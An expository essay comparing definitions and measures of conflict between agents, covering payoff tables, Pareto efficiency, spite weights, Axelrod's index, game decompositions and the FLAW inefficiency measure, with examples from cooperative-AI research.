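# Defining conflict between agents: avoidable welfare loss or costly harm to others

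## What a definition of conflict has to do, and the cases used to test it

Economists, political scientists, evolutionary biologists and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI) researchers study conflict between agents. An agent, in this literature, is anything that chooses between actions and fares better or worse as a result, such as a person, a firm, a state, an animal or a computer program. Researchers often want to know how prone an agent is to conflict, and whether different incentives or training would make it less so. They need a definition of conflict to measure this, but the fields do not share one. Some definitions count any result that leaves everyone worse off than they could have been, while others count harm that an agent gives something up to inflict.

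The choice matters because the same agent can count as peaceful under one definition and hostile under the other. Suppose a program manages a fishing fleet on a lake it shares with a rival, and both fish as hard as they can until the stock collapses. If conflict means avoidable welfare loss, the program is party to a serious conflict. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists the depletion of a common resource as conflict, alongside warfare and legal disputes. But if conflict requires an agent to give something up in order to hurt another, the program did nothing hostile, because every extra catch earned it money.

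### Games and payoff tables

In game theory, a game describes a situation in which the result of one agent's choice depends on what the others choose. It consists of the players, the actions open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. Noncooperative game theory also assumes that the players have no outside mechanism for enforcing agreements (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Game Theory and Ethics*).

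With two players, a table can hold the whole game. One player picks the row, the other picks the column, and each cell gives Row's payoff followed by Column's. The best-known example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which a prosecutor offers each of two robbers, held in separate cells, freedom for testifying against the other. Staying silent is "cooperating" and testifying is "defecting":

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
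|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If Column defects, Row gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better for Row either way, and by symmetry for Column too, so both defect and get 1 each when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997), any payoffs ranked in the same order produce the dilemma.

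Mutual defection here is a Nash equilibrium: a combination of actions from which no player can gain by changing its own action while the others keep theirs. *Institutional AI* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents through institutions, gives the condition in symbols. A combination of actions $a^*$ is an equilibrium if, for every player $i$ and every alternative action $a'_i$,

$$u_i(a^*) \geq u_i(a'_i, a^*_{-i}),$$

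where $u_i$ is player $i$'s payoff and $a^*_{-i}$ stands for what everybody else does.

This condition does not guarantee a good result or a unique one. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, discusses two other games alongside the Prisoner's Dilemma. In Stag Hunt, two hunters get 3 each if both hunt stag and 1 each if both hunt hare. If only one hunts stag, he gets 0 and the other gets 2. Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are equilibria, but both hunters do better with stag. In Chicken, two drivers race towards each other. Both get 0 if both swerve, and both get −10 if they crash. If only one swerves, he gets −1 and the other gets 1. There are two equilibria in which exactly one driver swerves, and a third in which each driver holds course with probability 1/10. In the third, they crash in one game in a hundred on average, even if neither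 wishes the other harm.

Repeating a game also changes it. In 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, at the Rand Corporation, had two colleagues play a Prisoner's Dilemma a hundred times in a row, and the pair did not defect in every round. In comments on their draft, the mathematician John Nash pointed out that this left open whether defection is rational in a single round.

### The Pareto frontier

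One outcome Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good for every agent and better for at least one. The Pareto frontier is the set of feasible outcomes from which no agent can gain unless another loses. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, (3, 3) dominates (1, 1), and the gap of 2 for each player is an avoidable welfare loss. The other three cells, including the lopsided ones, lie on the frontier, since moving from (5, 0) to (3, 3) would lower Row's payoff by 2. Pareto dominance leaves many pairs of outcomes unranked, which is why, as *On Existence, Mixtures, Computation and Efficiency in Multi-objective Games* (2018) observes, there are usually several efficient outcomes.

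The definition depends heavily on what counts as "feasible". Suppose the two players can toss a coin in public to decide which of them defects and which cooperates. Each then expects 2.5, the average of 5 and 0, which is less than the 3 each gets from mutual cooperation, so mutual cooperation stays on the frontier. If the lone defector's payoff were 7, each player would expect 3.5 from the coin toss and mutual cooperation would drop off the frontier, even though the players' motives would be the same.

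*Institutional AI* compares the equilibrium with a different benchmark, the outcome with the highest total payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that outcome is mutual cooperation, with a total of 6 against 2 for mutual defection, but it is unstable because either player can gain 2 by defecting. The paper describes this divergence as systematic in games where interests partly clash, which is too strong because in Stag Hunt the outcome with the highest total is itself an equilibrium. Using totals also requires that the players' payoffs be in comparable units, which Pareto comparisons don't need because they compare each agent's payoffs only with that same agent's payoffs in other outcomes.

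### Common interest, zero sum and mixed motives

Games can be roughly classified by how far the players' interests agree. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) states this classification in terms of learning agents' rewards. In a common-interest game, all agents share a reward function. In a zero-sum game, the rewards always add up to zero, so one side's gain is the other's equal loss. Constant-sum games, where the total is some other fixed number, are strategically the same. In a mixed-motive game, the agents' interests partly agree and partly clash.

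Agents in symmetric positions don't necessarily have common interests. Hammond and colleagues give the example of two agents whose preferences are opposed because they want the same prize and only one can win it. Hammond and colleagues also class the vast majority of real strategic interactions as mixed-motive. A social dilemma, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, is a mixed-motive game in which individual incentives lead to a result worse for all than mutual cooperation.

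### Material payoff and utility

The numbers in a payoff table can be material payoffs or utilities. A material payoff is what an agent receives in money, resources or score. A utility represents what the agent prefers, including any attitude it has toward the other agents. To turn years in prison into utilities in the prisoners' story, Arbital, an online encyclopedia, has to assume that each prisoner is strictly selfish, cares nothing for honour or reputation, and values every year avoided equally. If the prisoners are brothers who care about each other, the same prison terms may produce a different game.

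The simplest way to bring in attitudes to others is a weighted sum. With $x_1$ and $x_2$ for the two material payoffs, the first agent's utility is

$$U_1 = x_1 - s\,x_2,$$

where $s$ is the spite weight. At $s = 0$ the agent is selfish, at negative values it is altruistic, and at $s = 0.5$ it would give up anything less than 50 cents to cost the other agent a dollar. Levine (1998), in *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments*, uses the same form with the sign reversed, so that a negative coefficient means spite.

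Levine wanted to explain how people play the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division of 10 dollars and the other accepts it or leaves both with nothing. A selfish responder would accept any positive amount, but real responders often refuse. By the formula, someone who turns down 3 dollars to deny the proposer 7 must have a spite weight above 3/7. But a single fixed weight $s$ is best treated as a first approximation, because it did not fit the data. If responders were as spiteful as their refusals implied, proposers drawn from the same population should have demanded far more than they did. Levine therefore let the weight depend on the opponent, so that people are harsher to those they think are spiteful and kinder to those they think are generous.

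The formula also affects how games are classified. *How to study the evolution of parametrized games?* (2024) reports the same construction from evolutionary game theory, with a "degree of spite" between 0 and 1. At a weight of 1, the two utilities are $x_1 - x_2$ and $x_2 - x_1$, which add up to zero, so any game between two fully spiteful agents is zero-sum. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, mutual cooperation beats mutual defection by 2 for selfish players, by 1 when both have a weight of 0.5, and by 0 when both have a weight of 1. Whether two fully spiteful players have a common interest in avoiding mutual defection therefore depends on whether the analyst counts money or preferences.

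*Mechanism Design with Spiteful Agents* (Aradhye, Lagziel and Solan, 2025) studies bidders who maximise their own payoff first and hurt rivals only when doing so doesn't reduce that payoff. No positive spite weight, however small, describes these bidders exactly, because it would imply that they would give up some payoff to harm a rival. In an auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, a losing bidder can hurt the winner in this way by raising its own bid to just below the winning one. The paper's motivating example is Israel's 5G spectrum auction of 2020, in which the Cellcom group paid 30% more than Pelephone for an inferior bundle and its chief executive publicly accused the others of choosing to hurt it.

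### What the definition should achieve

A useful definition of conflict should exclude fair competition, such as a chess match or a shop undercutting its neighbour. It should also exclude plain self-interest, because otherwise almost any choice between people with different aims would qualify. It must include war and malicious destruction to keep the word's ordinary meaning. Hammond and colleagues, however, deliberately use "conflict" for every failure to cooperate in a mixed-motive setting, while acknowledging that others use the word more narrowly. They would count the ruined fishery as conflict even if everyone involved was merely selfish.

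The definition must also be measurable, which is difficult because nobody observes utility directly. Lehtinen (2011), in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory*, argues that choices cannot define the payoffs in a game, and that it is misleading to suppose an experiment could discover them. Experimenters rely on assumptions instead. Levine, for example, equates utility with money earned because the stakes are small, and assumes that subjects regard money returned to the experimenter as wasted.

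Material results are easier to observe, but they belong to the whole interaction rather than to any single agent. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) recommends Pareto-optimal equilibria, where they exist, as a goal for learning agents, but concedes that no agent can reach a Pareto-optimal outcome against an opponent that always defects. This is not literally true in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where an agent that cooperates with a constant defector gets 0 and the defector gets 5, an outcome on the Pareto frontier. That outcome is hardly cooperative, though, and measurement is still difficult because an agent's score will depend heavily on the other agents it interacts with.

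### Seven test cases

The following cases cover the situations where definitions are most likely to differ. All numbers are material payoffs. In the last three cases, they are changes from what each side would have had if the actor had done nothing.

| Case | What happens | Payoffs | Available alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The match | Two players compete for a prize of 10 | 10, 0 or 0, 10 | None with a different total |
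| 2. The Prisoner's Dilemma | Two players choose once, without a binding agreement | 3, 3 / 5, 0 / 0, 5 / 1, 1 | Any of the four cells |
| 3. The war | Two countries fight over a territory worth 100, with equal chances and costs of 10 each | 40, 40 on average; 90 to the winner and −10 to the loser | An equal split or a fair lottery, worth 50 to each on average |
| 4. The surrender | One country hands over the whole territory under threat, without a fight | 100, 0 | The same split or lottery |
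| 5. The burned money | Someone pays 1 to destroy 5 of a stranger's money | −1, −5 | 0, 0 |
| 6. The fine | Someone pays 1 to take 3 from a free-rider | −1, −3 | 0, 0 |
| 7. The price cut | A firm lowers its price and 4 of profit moves to it from a rival | +4, −4 | 0, 0 |

In the match, effort doesn't reduce either side's payoff and the prize cannot shrink. The war adapts an example that Clifton takes from the political scientist Robert Powell. If the territory is worth $d$, the first country wins with probability $p$, and fighting reduces each country's payoff by $c$, then the two countries expect $pd - c$ and $(1-p)d - c$, which is 40 each with these numbers. In Clifton's peaceful alternative, a simulator that both sides trust awards the territory with the same odds, so neither country loses $c$. The case has to include this alternative because, if the countries could only fight or surrender,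 no available outcome would be better for both than 40, 40.

Clifton points out in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* that harm to the opponent partly offsets a spiteful agent's own losses. In the war example, fighting instead of splitting lowers a selfish country's utility by 10 on average, but lowers the utility of a country with a spite weight of 0.5 by only 5.

The surrender case involves the same land but no battle. Surrendering is odd for the weaker-willed country, since fighting would have been worth 40 to it and giving in is worth nothing. So the case describes a country that misjudges its chances, dreads war for reasons not included in the table, or has a fixed disposition to yield.

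In both the burned money and the fine, the actor chooses an outcome in which both sides lose. Under the formula, an agent burns the stranger's money if its spite weight exceeds 1/5 and imposes the fine if the weight exceeds 1/3. Spite aimed at the result is not the only possible motive. *Rational Adversaries and the Maintenance of Fragility* (2025) cites "Joy of Destruction" research, in which the act of destroying another's resources can itself be a source of utility. The fine punishes a free-rider, someone who benefits from a common pool without paying into it, and may bring about contributions in later rounds that the table leaves out. The 3 that the free-rider loses goes to nobody, so the punisher does not profit directly. In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton want AI systems to punish uncooperative behaviour sometimes. They regard telling such punishment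 apart from spite as an unsolved problem that calls for clearer concepts and better tests.

The price cut raises the firm's utility by $4 + 4s$, which is positive for a selfish firm and larger for a spiteful one. Both would cut the price, so we can't tell from the cut alone which kind of firm made it. The table also omits the customers, who pay less. In markets, Hammond and colleagues treat cooperation between competitors as the failure and call it collusion.

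## Opposed interests, competition and conflict

The word "conflict" has long had two meanings. It can refer to a clash of interests, as when two people want the same job, or to actions people take against each other, such as fighting, striking or suing. Either can occur without the other, since two applicants for a job may never meet and two allies may shoot at each other by mistake.

Schelling (1960) observed in *The Strategy of Conflict* that theories of conflict are as diverse as the meanings of the word. Some scholars treat conflict as a disorder and look for its causes and cure. Others, including Schelling, take it for granted and study how rational participants try to win. For Schelling, winning means doing well by one's own values, so a country can win by avoiding a war, and a successful strike may be one that never takes place.

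### Pure conflict

Schelling reserved the term "pure conflict" for situations in which two antagonists' interests are completely opposed. In game theory these are the zero-sum games, and his standard example is chess. He thought pure conflict was rare in international affairs and that even a war would qualify only if it were one of complete extermination.

Schelling illustrated the range of possibilities with Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty, who are on separate trains and must each decide, without communicating, whether to get off at the next station. If Holmes wins a prize when they get off at different stations and Moriarty wins it when they get off at the same one, they are in pure conflict. If both win by getting off at the same station, whichever it is, they have a pure coordination problem. If both need to meet but each prefers a different station, they are playing what he called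 a mixed-motive game.

Pure conflict requires slightly more than opposite rankings. Suppose the possible payoffs to two players are (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10). The players rank these outcomes in opposite orders, but both would prefer a coin toss for the 10, worth an average of 5 to each, to a certain 4. Schelling therefore added that, where lotteries are possible, the outcomes of a pure-conflict game must lie on a straight downward-sloping line when plotted in utilities. He also excluded threats and bribes. If one player in the match (case 1) could threaten to burn the prize money, both would have an interest in preventing its destruction, and the match would no longer be pure conflict.

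This usage is awkward for measuring hostility because it makes a friendly chess match a purer conflict than most wars. It is also nearly the reverse of the definition based on avoidable welfare loss, because no outcome of a zero-sum game is worse for both players than another outcome.

### Axelrod's measure of conflict of interest

Most situations lie between pure conflict and complete agreement. In a 1967 article, the political scientist Robert Axelrod proposed a way to measure where they lie, which he developed in his book *Conflict of Interest* (1970). His measure applies to two parties who either reach an agreement or fall back on a fixed no-agreement outcome. Axelrod rescales each party's utility so that no agreement counts as 0 and the party's best outcome counts as 1. Each pair of demands is then a point in a unit square, and the conflict of interest is the share of the square's area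 where the two demands cannot both be met.

If two people must agree on how to divide 100 dollars, and each values money in proportion to its amount, the frontier is a straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1). It cuts the square in half, so the conflict of interest is 1/2. The conflict is smaller if two heirs, Ann and Ben, must divide a piano and a boat, and will lose both to legal fees if they can't agree. Ann gets 0.8 of her total value from the piano and 0.2 from the boat, and Ben's values are the reverse. Giving each the item they prefer yields (0.8, 0.8). Lotteries fill in the points between, so the frontier bulges outward from (1, 0) through (0.8, 0.8) to (0, 1). The area under it is 0.8, so the conflict of interest is 0.2.

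The rescaling avoids comparing one person's utility with another's, but it also removes information about the stakes. Two people dividing a dollar get the same score as two people dividing a million. The countries in the war (case 3) score 1/2 whether each would lose 10 or 1 by fighting, because the frontier between them is straight either way.

Axelrod often referred to the Prisoner's Dilemma (case 2), and his definition can be applied to it by treating mutual defection as the no-agreement outcome. The result depends on what counts as a player's best outcome. If it is the lone defector's 5, the infeasible share is 7/12, or about 0.58. But a player gets 5 only when the other gets 0, which is less than the 1 the other would get without an agreement. The most a player can expect while leaving the other with at least 1 is 4⅓, from a lottery between defecting alone and mutual cooperation. Using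 4⅓ as the best outcome makes the infeasible share 0.4. The Prisoner's Dilemma therefore involves more conflict of interest than dividing 100 dollars under the first choice of best outcome and less under the second, although the choice has nothing to do with how the players behave.

### Indices for experimental games

The psychologists Anatol Rapoport and Albert Chammah used a simpler index for the Prisoner's Dilemma in the 1960s. Write $R$ for each player's payoff from mutual cooperation, $P$ for the payoff from mutual defection, $T$ for the payoff to a lone defector and $S$ for the payoff to a lone cooperator. The index is

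$$\frac{R-P}{T-S}.$$

It divides what each player gains from mutual cooperation, compared with mutual defection, by the gap between the payoffs for exploiting and being exploited. In case 2 it is (3 − 1)/(5 − 0) = 0.4. Raising the payoff from mutual cooperation to 4 would increase it to 0.6, although defecting would still give a higher payoff whatever the other player did.

People do respond to these differences. Grinberg and Hristova report that the index is positively correlated with the probability of cooperating, although in theory a selfish player in a single round should defect at every value of it. This mismatch between theory and experiment has led researchers to devise various such indices, and it is the starting point of *A Taxonomy of Prisoner's Dilemma Indexes* by Stivers, Murphy and colleagues.

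Negotiation researchers had no comparable measure until Majer, Schweinsberg and colleagues (2022) proposed one in *Conflict Strength*, for tasks in which two people bargain over several issues at once. It compares what a negotiator can gain by cooperating with what they could gain by getting everything. An even split of a fixed sum is worth half as much as getting everything, but cooperation is worth more than half when the negotiators have different priorities, as Ann and Ben do. Unlike Axelrod, Majer and colleagues leave out what each side could get elsewhere if the talks failed. They justify this by noting that only 2 of the 68 negotiation studies they reviewed used such alternatives in a quantifiable way.

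### Splitting a game in two

Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, divide the game itself into a common-interest game and a zero-sum game. If $A$ and $B$ are the two players' payoffs, then

$$(A, B) = \left(\frac{A+B}{2}, \frac{A+B}{2}\right) + \left(\frac{A-B}{2}, \frac{B-A}{2}\right).$$

The first term is the common-interest part and the second is the zero-sum part. Every two-player game splits in exactly one way. For case 2 the result is:

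| Outcome | Whole game | Common-interest part | Zero-sum part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Only Row defects | 5, 0 | 2.5, 2.5 | 2.5, −2.5 |
| Only Column defects | 0, 5 | 2.5, 2.5 | −2.5, 2.5 |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

In the common-interest part, the players do best by cooperating. In the zero-sum part, each does better by defecting, whatever the other does.

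Kalai and Kalai use the split to work out a fair deal for players who can sign binding agreements and pay each other. In their example, two hot-dog vendors choose between a beach with 200 customers and an airport with 80, and share the customers equally if they choose the same place. The first vendor earns 3 dollars per customer and the second earns 1. Without a deal, both go to the beach and make 300 and 100 dollars. If the second vendor went to the airport instead, they would make 680 in total. Kalai and Kalai give each vendor half of the 680, then move 100 from the second to the first because that is the first vendor's advantage in the zero-sum part, which leaves them with 440 and 240. In their longer paper, *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (2011), they say they are not trying to describe how people settle such disputes in practice.

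*An Index of Competitiveness and Cooperativeness for Normal-Form Games* (2022) scores a game by its distance from its zero-sum part and its common-interest part. The score is lower the further the game is from the zero-sum part and the closer it is to the common-interest part. In well-known classes of experimental games, lower scores are associated with more cooperative behaviour.

### From interests to behaviour

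These correlations come from human subjects, and they may not hold for other agents. For an agent that cares only about its own payoff, the degree of opposition may make no difference at all. *Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games* (2016) identifies games that are strategically equivalent both to a zero-sum game and to a common-interest game. Two games are strategically equivalent, roughly, if each player gains or loses the same amount by switching actions in one as in the other. A Prisoner's Dilemma can have this property if the payoff from mutual defection is 2 rather than 1:

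| Game | Both cooperate | Only Row defects | Only Column defects | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3, 3 | 5, 0 | 0, 5 | 2, 2 |
| Zero-sum game | 0, 0 | 2, −2 | −2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Common-interest game | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 4, 4 |

In all three games, a player gains 2 by defecting, whatever the other does, so a selfish agent defects in all of them. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this contributes to a loss for both players. In the zero-sum game it hurts only the other player, and in the common-interest game it helps them both. An observer who saw only the agent's choices could not tell which game it was playing.

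Axelrod expected his measure to predict behaviour. *Stubbornness, Power, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Multiple Equilibria* (Hausken, 2007) quotes his claim that, other things being equal, more conflict of interest makes "conflictful behavior" more probable. Hausken objects that Axelrod never defined this behaviour in general. Its meaning is clear enough in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but elsewhere Axelrod said only that it would differ from one political process to another.

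Hausken studies games like Chicken, in which each player prefers a different equilibrium and can either hold out for it or give in. In one numerical example, using a version of Axelrod's measure without lotteries, the conflict of interest is 1/6. It rises to 2/3 when each player gets an extra strategy, which adds some higher payoffs that neither could reasonably hope to secure. It is hard to see why such payoffs should make the players four times as conflict-prone.

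Hausken and Axelrod also disagree about what happens when players lose less by holding out. In the version Hausken analyses, Axelrod's measure goes up. Hausken argues that conflict should become less frequent, because if one player loses nothing by holding out, the other will anticipate this and give way. The argument works when only one player can hold out without loss. If both can, both can safely insist, and they end up without an agreement in the situation where Hausken's principle predicts the least conflict.

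Malouf and Roth (1981), in *Disagreement in Bargaining*, tested Axelrod's measure in an experiment. The measure was a good predictor of how long bargainers took to agree, but not of how often they failed to agree. So it may be useful if conflict is defined as delay, but much less so if it is defined as breakdown.

These measures are all computed from a game's payoffs, so they cannot rank two agents playing the same game. Researchers can still use them to design tests. One agent may cooperate less than another because it played harsher games, and a researcher can rule this out by giving both agents games with the same range of index values.

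### How social scientists separated competition from conflict

Sociologists tried to define conflictful behaviour well before Axelrod. Robert Park and Ernest Burgess, in their 1921 textbook *Introduction to the Science of Sociology*, described competition as continuous and impersonal and conflict as intermittent and personal. Competitors need not be in contact or even know of each other, as when plants compete for light. Park and Burgess held that conflict is always conscious.

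In *Conflict and Defense* (1962), the economist Kenneth Boulding wrote that two parties compete if the positions they might occupy are incompatible, and are in conflict if they are also aware of this and each wants a position that is incompatible with the other's wishes. The sociologist Lewis Coser had defined conflict more strictly in *The Functions of Social Conflict* (1956), as a struggle over values, or over scarce status, power and resources, in which the opponents aim to neutralise, injure or eliminate their rivals.

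Morton Deutsch, a social psychologist, separated the two ideas more completely in *The Resolution of Conflict* (1973). He defined competition as an opposition of goals, and held that conflict occurs whenever one party's activity obstructs, injures or otherwise interferes with another's. Parents who both want their son's mosquito bites to heal can therefore be in conflict over how to treat them without competing. Others, such as Raymond Mack and Richard Snyder (1957), distinguished competition by its rules, which strictly limit what competitors may do to each other in pursuing a scarce object.

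These definitions suggest three criteria: awareness of the rival, interference with the rival, and the absence of rules that limit the means. A good definition should exclude both the match and the price cut (case 7), so they are useful tests.

Awareness is a poor test for distinguishing conflict from competition. Two chess players know that they can't both win, so their match is a conflict under Boulding's definition. A firm that cuts its price in a large market may not know whose customers it is taking, while a shop with one competitor across the street does. Even if the payoffs are +4 and −4 in both markets, only the shop would be in conflict.

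What counts as interference depends on how broadly one reads the term. A chess player and a sprinter may both be competing for the same prize of 10, but the chess player obstructs the opponent's plans with almost every move, while a sprinter who stays in lane doesn't obstruct anyone. The price cut leaves the rival free to sell at any price but makes its selling less effective, and Deutsch's definition is broad enough to include that.

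A criterion based on rules correctly excludes the match and, in most markets, the price cut. But it also excludes some real conflicts, such as duels, which had elaborate rules even though the duellists were trying to wound or kill each other. The result also depends on who writes the rules, since a cartel would regard a price cut as a serious breach.

Coser's condition handles duels better because it concerns what the parties are trying to do. It excludes a firm that cuts its price to earn more and includes one that wants to drive its rival out of business. But the two price cuts look the same, so an observer would have to see what each firm does when it has another option. If a firm could earn 5 by entering a new market and leaving its rival alone, but instead cuts its price for a gain of 4, it gives up 1 and costs its rival 4. Unless it has misjudged the new market or expects to recover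 the money later, that is good evidence that it wants the rival to lose.

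## Conflict as an outcome below the Pareto frontier

Hammond and colleagues define conflict as any outcome of a mixed-motive setting that lies off the Pareto frontier. Outcomes are usually easier to observe than what agents wanted to happen to each other. Mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma (case 2) is a conflict because both players would have done better by cooperating. The war (case 3) is also a conflict because a lottery for the territory would have spared both countries the losses from fighting. The match (case 1) isn't, since each player can gain only what the other loses.

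Clifton uses nearly the same test for what he calls costly conflict, which occurs when all the agents involved prefer some other outcome to the one they got. The two tests can give different results when harming someone costs nothing. Suppose the vandal in case 5 could destroy 5 of a stranger's money for nothing instead of paying 1. Leaving the money alone would have been better for the stranger and no worse for the vandal, so the outcome is below the Pareto frontier. But the vandal doesn't prefer the alternative, so by Clifton's test there is no costly conflict.

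### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues place conflict in a decision tree with two questions. The first is whether we want the agents to cooperate. If we don't and they cooperate anyway, as when firms fix prices, the failure is collusion. If we do and they don't, the second question is how far their objectives overlap. The failure is miscoordination if their objectives are identical and conflict if they partly overlap. The tree has no label for agents with completely opposed objectives, because they have no joint gains to miss. Hammond and colleagues chose "conflict" over "cooperation failure", despite its narrower common use, to keep it distinct from miscoordination.

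They illustrate miscoordination with two copies of the language model GPT-3.5 acting as drivers. They trained one to make way for emergency vehicles by pulling over to the right, as in the United States, and the other by pulling over to the left, as in India. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. If each driver had also preferred the other to pull over, the same blocked road would have counted as a conflict.

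The boundary between conflict and miscoordination is not sharp, and Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that miscoordination can also happen when objectives are very similar but not identical. In Stag Hunt, the hunters' payoffs differ when only one of them hunts stag, so their objectives are not identical. If both end up hunting hare, this is a conflict under a literal reading of the definition, though most people would call it a failure to coordinate.

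Whether cooperation is desirable is a harder question. Two firms that undercut each other can end up like two defecting prisoners, each earning less than if both had kept their prices high. Hammond and colleagues don't call this conflict, because competition between firms benefits their customers. Treating the customers as players could lead to the same conclusion, since high prices would make them worse off and so wouldn't be an improvement for everyone. Either way, someone has to decide whose interests count before using the Pareto frontier to identify conflict.

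### Measuring the distance to the frontier

The definition determines only whether an outcome is a conflict. To compare the severity of two conflicts, a researcher needs one of several measures of how much the agents lost.

The simplest measure is lost total welfare. Mutual defection in case 2 loses 4 of a possible 6, or two-thirds. Computer scientists often make the same comparison with the "price of anarchy", which is the best total divided by the total in the worst equilibrium. In this game it is 6/2 = 3. In *How to measure efficiency?*, Legrand and Touati (2007) define it for a class of games as the largest ratio that any game in the class produces.

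Other measures avoid adding one player's payoff to another's. The proportional shortfall measures how far the players could raise their payoffs in the same proportion before reaching the frontier. From (1, 1), the players could triple their payoffs to (3, 3), so each gets a third of what was available and the shortfall is 2/3. The Nash product multiplies the players' gains over the disagreement point. If that point is (0, 0), the product is 9 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, which is 8/9 lower.

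Gonczarowski and Segev (2024), in *Quantifying Inefficiency*, propose a measure that they call the frontier-normalized loss in average welfare, or FLAW. They first rescale each agent's utility $u_i$ so that the agent's worst outcome on the Pareto frontier, with utility $w_i$, counts as 0 and its best outcome there, with utility $b_i$, counts as 1. They then average across the $n$ agents:

$$V(x) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{u_1(x)-w_1}{b_1-w_1} + \dots + \frac{u_n(x)-w_n}{b_n-w_n}\right).$$

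The FLAW of an outcome is the highest attainable value of $V$ minus the value of $V$ at that outcome. In case 2, each player's payoff on the frontier ranges from 0 to 5. $V$ is therefore 3/5 for mutual cooperation and 1/5 for mutual defection, so mutual defection has a FLAW of 0.4.

The table applies each measure to case 2. The last two columns show whether the result stays the same if we express one player's payoffs in different units or add a fixed sum to everyone's payoffs.

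| Measure | Both defect (1, 1) | Only one defects (5, 0) | Survives a change of one player's units | Survives adding a fixed sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost total welfare | 4 | 1 | No | Yes |
| Share of best total lost | 2/3 | 1/6 | No | No |
| Price of anarchy | 3 | Not an equilibrium | No | No |
| Proportional shortfall | 2/3 | 0 | Yes | No |
| Share of best Nash product lost | 8/9 | All of it | Yes | Yes, if the disagreement point moves too |
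| FLAW | 0.4 | 0.1 | Yes | Yes |

Totals depend on the units used for each player's payoffs. If we multiply all of Column's payoffs by 10, as if counting them in dimes instead of dollars, mutual cooperation has a total of 33, while the outcome in which only Column defects has a total of 50. Judged by totals, the players should then let Column exploit Row, because mutual cooperation falls 17 short. We can convert dimes back into dollars, but we have no such exchange rate between the players' utilities.

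Paying each player 10 for taking part doesn't change the choice they face, and mutual defection still loses 4. But the price of anarchy falls from 3 to 26/22, or about 1.2, and the proportional shortfall falls from 2/3 to 2/13. These ratios make sense only if the payoff scale has a meaningful zero, as it does for driving times or fish caught.

Gonczarowski and Segev prove that, apart from the choice of unit, FLAW is the only measure that satisfies six conditions. For instance, the score must fall when some agents become better off and none worse off, a lottery's score must be the average of its possible results' scores, and at least one outcome must score zero. FLAW also has the advantage that options nobody would want don't affect it. Suppose we added to case 2 a fifth outcome in which both players lose 95. Mutual defection would still have a FLAW of 0.4, because FLAW rescales utilities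 using only the outcomes on the frontier. If we rescaled across all outcomes instead, the loss would shrink from 0.4 to 0.02.

FLAW builds in a comparison between the agents' utilities, so nobody has to supply one. It gives each agent's range of utility along the frontier the same weight, even if one agent's life is at stake and the other stands to lose only a parking space.

FLAW can also be positive for outcomes on the frontier, such as when only one player defects. Gonczarowski and Segev regard this as an advantage. If one driver has a road to himself while everybody else crowds onto another, moving some of the others would slow him down, so the outcome is Pareto-efficient. But the drivers spend far more total time driving than necessary.

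Legrand and Touati draw the opposite lesson from an example in computer scheduling. Three programs share a machine. The first earns 100 from a full day's use, and the other two earn 1 each. Dividing the day equally maximises the Nash product, and no program can gain unless another loses. But the total is then 34, whereas giving the first program the whole day would yield 100, a ratio of 2.9. As the first program's full-day earnings grow, the ratio approaches 3, the number of programs. Legrand and Touati doubt that a measure captures what people mean by the price of anarchy if it scores a fair and efficient division so poorly. They argue for measuring the distance to the frontier instead. This seems right for conflict, since the programs are not wasting anything. Of the measures in the table, only the proportional shortfall gives one-sided defection a score of zero.

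### Which alternatives count as feasible

One-sided defection lies on the frontier, so it is not a conflict under the Pareto definition. This changes if the players can pay each other. If Column would otherwise defect alone, both could instead cooperate, and Row could pay Column 2.5 out of its 3. Row would then have 0.5 instead of 0, and Column 5.5 instead of 5. One-sided defection therefore falls below the frontier when such payments are possible, and counts as a conflict even if neither player considered one.

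If players can transfer payoffs freely, every outcome with less than the highest possible total payoff is below the Pareto frontier. Defining conflict as any such outcome makes the notion very broad. For example, if I would sell my house for 100 and you would pay 120 for it, we both lose out by not trading, so we would count as being in conflict even if we had never met.

Lotteries can have a similar effect. Clifton discusses two countries that want the same holy site, which they can't divide. A lottery would be better for both than fighting, but unless they had committed beforehand to honour the result, the loser would have no reason to accept it. So whether the war counts as a conflict depends on whether we include the lottery among the possible outcomes, and that may depend on whether we assume the countries can bind themselves.

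The feasible outcomes should include those that agents can secure only through binding agreements. In a single round of case 2, selfish players who can't make such agreements will both defect. If we counted mutual defection as the only feasible outcome, the best-known example of avoidable loss would no longer qualify as one. Clifton treats the inability to make a binding commitment as a cause of conflict, which implies that the agreement the agents failed to reach was in some sense available. He cites a theorem by Kalai and colleagues (2010) that gives this some support. If agents know the whole game, can commit to cooperating on condition that others do, and can randomise together, they can reach, in equilibrium, any efficient outcome that is better for each of them than what it could guarantee alone.

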